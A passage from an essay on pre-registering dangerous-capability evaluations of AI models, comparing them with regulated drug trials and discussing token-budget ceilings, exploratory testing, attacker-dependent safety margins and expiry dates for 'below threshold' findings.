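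Finally, an elicitation plan has no equivalent of the regulator. ICH expects a company to submit its adaptation rules, its simulations and its plan for protecting interim results before a confirmatory trial starts. When the company later applies to sell the drug, it must say whether it followed the rules, explain any deviation and provide the monitoring committee's minutes. A company that can't do this may not get its drug approved. An AI developer can usually write the plan, carry it out and judge the result itself.

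Careful record-keeping only partly makes up for this. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of whether language models follow stated scoring rules, hashed its design before the main run, producing a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It also logged every later change with a reason. The paper still calls this record self-attested, because its only outside timestamp dates from just before grading, when some of the models' answers already existed. An institute that held the registered plan could confirm its date and, like a regulator, object to a weak rule before testing starts, such as a fine-tuning trigger set too high.

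### Attackers will not stop at the ceiling

The most serious objection to a fixed protocol is that it limits the testers' search without limiting anyone else's. The team stops at 50 million tokens and 400 hours, but anyone who steals the weights can keep working on the model for years, and thousands of ordinary users can share the tricks they find. If the rules make testers stop sooner than they otherwise would, registration makes the test less informative even as it makes it look more respectable.

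Evidence on token budgets supports this. In MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI, models have to rebuild existing programs from scratch. According to AISI, one recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on it to make progress that earlier models could not. Going from 50 million tokens to 1 billion takes a little over four doublings, so if each doubling added two points, the imagined model would rise from 12.7% to about 21%, above the threshold. AISI also expects abilities that are too expensive today to become more accessible as the price of tokens falls.

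A protocol can meet part of this objection by treating its rules as a minimum. In the illustrative protocol, the team can't stop while a trigger applies unless it has reached the ceiling, whereas an unregistered team can stop after an afternoon. The ceiling limits only the work behind the registered score. Once the institute has recorded that score, anyone can keep searching with more tokens, new tools or further training, as long as they label the results exploratory.

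Exploratory results should count only as evidence against a finding of "below threshold". If an exploratory set-up seems to reach 20%, the developer should suspend that finding until someone has tried the set-up on fresh tasks. If exploratory work finds nothing, the registered finding stands but gets no stronger. Under this rule, extra searching can only reduce the chance of wrongly clearing a model. It will raise some false alarms, because a team that tries fifty set-ups will sometimes get a lucky score. The retest on fresh tasks is meant to catch these.

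Like the compute limit for fine-tuning, the ceiling should depend on the attacker the developer has in mind. The AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. For a stronger attacker, the developer could raise the ceiling or leave a margin below the dangerous pass rate. If a pass rate of 30% would be dangerous, for example, it could set the threshold at 20% to allow for methods the testers did not find. The margin would be a guess at first. AISI is trying to forecast performance at large budgets from runs at smaller ones, and reliable forecasts would give developers a better basis for choosing the margin.

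None of this puts an upper limit on what a determined attacker might achieve, and neither would a larger minimum. The finding should therefore have an expiry date. A developer might agree to repeat the test after six months, or as soon as an exploratory set-up beats the frozen one by five points on the development tasks.
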